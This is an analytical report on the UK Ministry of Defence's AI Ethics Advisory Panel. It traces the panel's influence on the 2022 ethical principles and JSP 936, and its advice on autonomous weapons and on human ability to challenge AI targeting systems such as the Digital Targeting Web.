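According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, Blanchard argues that an AI system may mistake a civilian for a combatant because it works badly in an unfamiliar environment, reflects biases in its data or is vulnerable to deception. On this view, harm follows only if a human accepts the false information and acts on it, so reducing the risk depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

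One contributor said that focusing on isolated examples misses a gradual change, in which militaries build more of their legal and ethical checks around what machines require and human judgement becomes less central. The panel also heard that AI used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. If several systems have each contributed to smaller steps, the commander may not know how much of the final picture came from AI. Attendees suggested that future doctrine could cover how to trace these contributions and how people had checked them.

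A later case suggests that the ability to challenge a system may not be enough. On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people. Drone Wars UK cites a Bloomberg investigation, based partly on anonymous officials, which reported that some US personnel had expected the AI-enabled Maven targeting system to flag out-of-date intelligence. The Pentagon had not released its own findings. If Bloomberg's account is correct, those personnel could have questioned the intelligence but assumed that the software would check it.

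In July 2025, five months before Blanchard's talk, the MoD invited companies to develop AI to support the Army's targeting decisions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*. The December minutes do not mention that programme or any other British targeting system.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention have dominated public debate about military AI, but they were not a main item at any panel meeting from October 2021 onwards. They came up mostly in updates on international talks. In October 2021 the DAU reported growing public and parliamentary interest in them, and agreed to review what its forthcoming policy would include on the subject.

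In July 2022, members discussed United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Ministry of Defence record, the UK needed to take the lead on international norms, but one unnamed member considered its position too "cautious" for that. Moyes then argued that clearer norms would give industry more certainty and could bring the UK geopolitical advantage. If the UK talked about norms without acting, it would be vulnerable to processes developed by other states.

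Members also saw "bounded autonomy" as a key way to manage concerns about adaptive systems. They noted that the new policy had subtly changed the focus to "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase Drone Wars UK calls "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Attendees at the January 2024 meeting partly conceded this problem when they said that more work was needed on what meaningful human control would look like for different systems.

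The panel returned to diplomacy in later meetings. In April 2023 officials reported on a Dutch summit on military AI, where 60 people had attended a UK workshop. In September 2023 members noted calls for the UN Secretary-General to ask states about regulating autonomous weapons, and the MoD pointed to its active part in the UN talks. A year later the panel heard about a second summit, in Seoul, where the UK had pressed for more attention to strategic stability and escalation. Lee proposed a future item on public perceptions of autonomous weapons and human dignity, but neither of the next two meetings included it.

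One explanation may be that the UK Ministry of Defence treats autonomous weapons chiefly as a diplomatic matter. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's report on its Responsible AI Senior Officers, describes the UN as one route for advancing norms on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. The ministry also redacted much of the July 2022 and April 2023 discussions, so it may have removed more substantial exchanges.

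### Refreshing the 2022 policy

In December 2025 Moore-Bick told the panel that the MoD wanted to refresh its approach to AI. The 2022 policy predated ChatGPT, and the Strategic Defence Review had since put more emphasis on AI as a way to strengthen the armed forces. He said a refresh was a chance to reaffirm the ethical principles and "ambitious AI adoption", and asked what needed further development.

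Members said the new text should focus on "the ethical risks of *not* using AI" (emphasis added), while keeping in mind problems such as automation bias. The minutes include no example, but a common argument is that if AI could help a medic save a soldier or an analyst notice a civilian, leaving it out would also do harm. That argument depends on the system working as well as its supporters expect, which testing would need to establish. Members also wanted to guard against exaggerated claims, with clear definitions to prevent "AI washing" and case studies that explained products' limitations as well as their benefits.

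They also asked for the policy to cover agentic AI, cyber security and the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. They thought ethics should be an "enabler", setting clear boundaries so that people can decide with confidence and move faster. They also thought the defence review had missed an opportunity to give more recognition to the MoD's responsibility for shaping laws and norms on military AI.

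Their most specific request was for the MoD to establish "ways for the human to disagree with the machine", because AI might reduce people's opportunities to meaningfully influence a system's output. Attendees had raised the same need in February, when they discussed training people to disagree with AI agents. The December minutes do not describe how this would work in a real system, such as how much time an operator would have to object, what other information they could consult, or what would happen to an attack in the meantime.

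## What the record shows about the panel's influence

To show that the panel influenced MoD policy, one has to find advice in the minutes, match it to a later policy change, and work out whether the panel caused that change. The minutes help with the first two steps but only partly with the third. The DAU both wrote the minutes and drafted the principles, so the same team chose which remarks to record and which to act on. It had little reason to record that it had rejected a suggestion, and it could credit the panel with ideas it already held. The ministry had also consulted more than 120 people from over 80 organisations before the panel first met, according to the minutes of that meeting, and any of them could have made the same points as the panel.

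The panel may also have had influence that the record does not show. Members sent in written comments that the MoD has not published, and the redactions conceal some of what they said in meetings.

The record offers fairly good evidence of the panel's influence in one small case, the members' request to be named. The Ministry of Defence minute of October 2021 lists the request as an action for the DAU, and the policy of June 2022 named the members. However, the ministry had already promised to disclose the membership, so the panel may only have prompted it to keep that promise.

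### The ethical principles

The principles allow the fullest comparison, because the first minute records members' objections under each heading and the final text is public. The drafts are not public, so the comparison relies on the draft headings and the few phrases that the secretariat or members quoted.

The first draft heading, Humanity, drew the most criticism. Taddeo said nobody would dispute that AI should be humane, and that the wording could distract from the wide range of uses the principles were meant to cover. Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam found the heading unclear and thought it overlapped with international humanitarian law, in which "humanity" already has a technical meaning. Ekelhof wanted to avoid that law's language but include military necessity, one of its central concepts. Akande saw no problem with the overlap as long as it did not hold the MoD to a lower standard than the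 law alone. Angela McLean, then Chief Scientific Adviser, objected that the phrase "where reasonably possible" could cover many outcomes.

According to the Ministry of Defence minute, members at the second meeting discussed whether the principle should take account of environmental damage. They also asked whether there might be an ethical obligation to develop some kinds of AI.

Much of this advice matches the final text, which is in an annex to the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The heading became Human-Centricity, and the principle requires the MoD to assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. It also covers environmental impacts and takes account of military necessity. It accepts that there may be "a strong ethical case" for using AI but does not call this an obligation. The preamble meets Akande's condition because it leaves existing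 legal duties in force. McLean's phrase was dropped, but the new requirement that effects be "as positive as possible" is hardly more precise.

It is less clear when the first principle's heading changed. The minute of 26 March 2021 still refers to the "Humanity principle", so the name probably changed after the second meeting. In October the DAU told members that it had made "minor wording changes" in response to their written comments. Either the DAU counted the new heading as a minor change, or officials changed it later. The panel did not meet again until after publication. The criticism in March may have prompted the change, but nobody recorded why it was made.

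The second heading changed from Accountability to Responsibility. Taddeo had argued that these were different concepts and that moral responsibility should underpin accountability. The published principle follows that order, requiring clear human responsibility for AI systems, "ensuring accountability for their outcomes". It also describes humans as "unique moral agents". This is the closest match between a named member's advice and the final wording. The DAU's own list of questions for the meeting did not include the distinction, which makes it more likely that the idea came from her.

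The MoD did not follow the panel's advice on human control. Moyes wanted to separate control from accountability, and Ekelhof agreed that each should have its own principle. The ministry kept control inside the Responsibility principle, and the minutes record no reason. With a separate principle, a project could have failed on control even if it had assigned every responsibility correctly. The published principle requires teams to define how humans exercise control and states that human judgement over outcomes is essential, but sets no minimum level of control.

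The third heading shows why a match alone is weak evidence of the panel's influence. The DAU asked the panel whether "explainability" or "understanding" set the higher standard, and the MoD later chose "understanding". None of the unredacted remarks answers the question, and the MoD redacted Colosimo's comment on that principle. The drafters may already have preferred "understanding".

Members' other suggestions had mixed results:

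| Advice in March 2021 | Published text of June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Moyes: describe the understanding that different uses require | Lists kinds of knowledge that staff may need, but does not work through particular uses |
| Moyes: broaden the idea of harm | Includes privacy, environmental effects and unintended military harms, but excludes harms "already accepted" under existing frameworks |
| Ramchurn: put less emphasis on bias, which often comes from poor data management or training | Calls for careful management of datasets, but still treats discrimination as "of particular concern" |
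| Ekelhof: recast bias and harm mitigation as "equitable and safe" | Keeps the original heading |
| Jaya-Ratnam: leave trust out of the reliability principle | Requires systems to be reliable, robust and secure; mentions trust only as something staff can build |
| Ekelhof: refer to the whole life of a system | Applies the principles "across the entire lifecycle" |
| Colosimo: state acceptable thresholds for failure | Calls for performance thresholds but sets none |
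| Moyes and Lovegrove: distinguish weapons from other uses | Applies the same principles "from battlespace to back office", without a classification |

The request in the last row, for a "clear taxonomy" of uses, came from the Permanent Secretary, Stephen Lovegrove, who repeated it in his closing remarks, so missing advice does not necessarily mean that the MoD ignored outsiders. The policy does cover autonomous weapons in a separate annex, but it also states that the panel was not involved in policy on those weapons or on AI safety.

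The wording may have kept changing after the panel last saw it. CDEI's blog post on the launch summarised the reliability principle as requiring AI to be "demonstrably safe, reliable, robust and secure". The official version omits "safe", although the DAU had asked the panel in March 2021 whether to add language about safety. CDEI may have been working from another draft.

The minutes show that the DAU had drafted all five principles before the panel first met, and all five survived in the same order. The Ministry of Defence's statement on gov.uk that the panel's expertise "underpinned" the principles is therefore too strong. Taddeo described the process better to the House of Lords committee in 2023. According to Drone Wars UK, she said that members had been given drafts and that their role so far had been "to give feedback". Her account leaves open how much the feedback mattered, but judging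 by the first two principles, it probably affected the wording a good deal and the overall design much less.

### Project teams and JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024) credits the panel most directly in its minute for 25 January. The minute records that the ministry was continuing to work with AI project teams "as recommended by the panel", and was building a collection of case studies.

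There is some support for this. Jaya-Ratnam and Moyes had asked for practical examples in April 2023, and the panel heard about the CDEI workshops that September. But the minute of the September meeting records approval of the workshops, not a recommendation to hold more, and the DAU and CDEI had already started the work. The panel probably encouraged the ministry to continue something it was inclined to do anyway. In December 2025 members were still suggesting case studies to show how the ministry had applied the principles.

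The panel's part in JSP 936 is harder to trace. In January 2024 the chair said the MoD had been developing the rulebook over the previous year. The 24 May minutes in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024) show that the text was not open for comment by then. The unredacted passages of the minutes record no discussion of a draft. Members may still have seen one, since the redacted paper of April 2023 dealt with implementation and might have been an early version. In September 2023 the DAU said it had revised the items from the April meeting "based on the panel's feedback", but most of the feedback is redacted and the minutes do not describe the revisions.

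Some of the rules in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) resemble the panel's advice. One covers the handover of AI systems between organisations, which had worried members in September 2023. The senior officer responsible must check that the recipient has proper accountability arrangements, and the new officer must understand and accept the risk. This rule matches the panel's advice well, but the 2022 policy had already called for clear responsibility from development to decommissioning, so the panel could have sharpened the rule without being its source.

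JSP 936 gives the panel no task. Defence organisations send annual statements of ethical assurance to the Second Permanent Secretary, and teams refer the most serious or contentious risks to the DAU. A project could therefore meet every requirement in JSP 936 without the panel hearing about it.

Drone Wars UK judged in August 2023 that the panel was constructive and the ministry slow. It pointed out that thirty months after the panel's first meeting, the MoD had still not produced guidance for applying the principles, even though work on AI systems was going ahead. The criticism was fair at the time. JSP 936 later provided much of the missing guidance, but it reached staff almost two years after the principles came out, and the guidance on ethical risk assessment planned for its second part was still unfinished when the public version appeared in November 2024.

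In July 2022, David Whetham remarked that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". The group replied that principles which never obstruct unethical conduct are pointless. This criticism was weaker because the Ministry of Defence record gives his remark in a single line. He may have meant that the principles should not block action, or that staff would ignore them if they saw them as obstacles.

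### The Senior Officers' report

There is no sign that the panel received the analysis of assurance statements promised in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025). The MoD did publish a summary of the statements in *Laying the Groundwork* in October 2025.

The UK Ministry of Defence's report found that responsible AI was at a "formative stage" across defence. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI. All the statements identified a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge. The report also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but readers cannot check this because the report gives no count of AI systems by risk level and no example of a project that an organisation stopped or changed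 on ethical grounds. Its closing paragraph promises action on "the report's recommendations", but the published version lists none, so a fuller internal version may exist.

The report therefore gives the public the promised analysis in general terms. It does not show that the panel discussed the statements or saw them before publication. The statements were a chance for members to learn how organisations were applying the policy and to question their claims. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) called the panel's support "very helpful" and anticipated further meetings on the Senior Officers' challenges. Some of the officers observed the February 2025 meeting, but their work was not a main item at either of the two later meetings.

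The report calls the panel "instrumental" in developing the principles and credits it with reviewing draft policy, proposing best practice from outside defence and examining case studies. But it describes a different body, the AI Expert Group, as the "central mechanism" for sharing experience of suppliers among the Senior Officers. That group is made up of people from industry and universities.

### Proposals for stronger powers

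In October 2021, members discussed whether a separate, independent board could take on assurance within defence, but the minutes record no answer.

Nine months later the panel considered its own status. The consensus was "broadly" that it should remain a "community of expertise", because this protected members' independence and allowed open discussion. Six of the fourteen people listed as attending were MoD officials or officers, so this was not necessarily the view of the outsiders alone. A good argument for the arrangement is that advisers who do not approve systems do not have to defend them afterwards. Peter Lee expressed a similar view in April 2023, adding that any annual report by the panel should include challenging voices, because it would be more credible if it looked less uniform. The chair agreed that the panel should be an "independent, critical friend", according to the Ministry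 of Defence readout. The drawback is that the ministry can disregard the panel's advice without giving reasons.

Taddeo told the Lords that the panel was "a good effort in the right direction" but should not be considered sufficient. She wanted a second board to oversee the move from principles to practice, one "with a stick, so to speak, that can veto or review operations". It would also have to meet high standards of transparency. Her proposal was consistent with the consensus of July 2022, because the panel could stay informal while the new board handled enforcement.

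According to the January 2024 minute, the board could consider "tolerance thresholds", which seems to mean deciding how far a system may fall short of an ethical requirement, given the size of the risk. Moore-Bick called this a useful vision and said the MoD was considering what to learn from it.

JSP 936 did not create the board, but it requires teams to halt development or deployment when a system poses unacceptable ethical risks, and risky projects can be referred to senior committees or ministers. The power to stop a project therefore stays within the ministry's own chain of approval. The rulebook also says that large or ethically risky projects "should" have a means of independent ethics assurance, a weaker version of the idea from October 2021.

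Drone Wars UK had complained that ethical decisions would rest with "the same people who are responsible for winning battles". One reply is that ministers answer to Parliament for military operations and a board of outside experts would not. This is a serious objection to giving such a board a veto over operations, but a much weaker one to having it review systems before the MoD buys them and publish its reasons.

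By December 2025 the members' recorded request was far more modest. They asked for more frequent meetings.

### Targeting programmes

No named British weapon or targeting programme appears in the visible text of the minutes. The closest is "EC2 Spearhead", whose representatives are on the attendance list for September 2023. They may have been connected with the command-and-control project discussed that day, as "C2" usually stands for command and control.

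By the time of the last recorded meeting, the MoD had a large programme it could have brought to the panel. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* describes Project ASGARD, a network that uses AI and other technology to speed up lethal strikes. ASGARD is part of the £1 billion Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to link sensors, weapons and decision-makers across the armed forces. The MoD has awarded contracts for the Army targeting software it sought in July 2025, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system*.

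POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, describes the Digital Targeting Web as a decision support system for human operators. Alex Blanchard discussed such systems with the panel in December 2025, so the advice from that meeting on disagreeing with the machine and tracing AI contributions applies to the Web. Tracing would be particularly important in a network that combines many sources. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the defence think tank RUSI in November 2026, calls the Web a "targeting superstructure" and argues that its success depends partly on trust.

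The plans and the advice could conflict over speed. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) states the aim of sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and assessing faster than adversaries. Software that shortens the time needed to collect and sort information could give an operator longer to question a recommendation, but the operator could have less time if commanders use the time saved to strike sooner.

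The 2022 policy would allow either. It says the MoD can exercise "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without always having a person supervise in real time, for instance by setting a system's limits in advance. This makes sense in the policy's example of a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles, where a human might react too slowly. The panel's advice is more demanding, because a person can disagree with a recommendation only if they see it in time to reject it.

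In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raised concerns about human control under the British plans and criticised the MoD for failing to record civilian harm. Such records would also be relevant to the panel's advice, because without them it would be hard to tell whether operators who were free to overrule the software were catching its mistakes.
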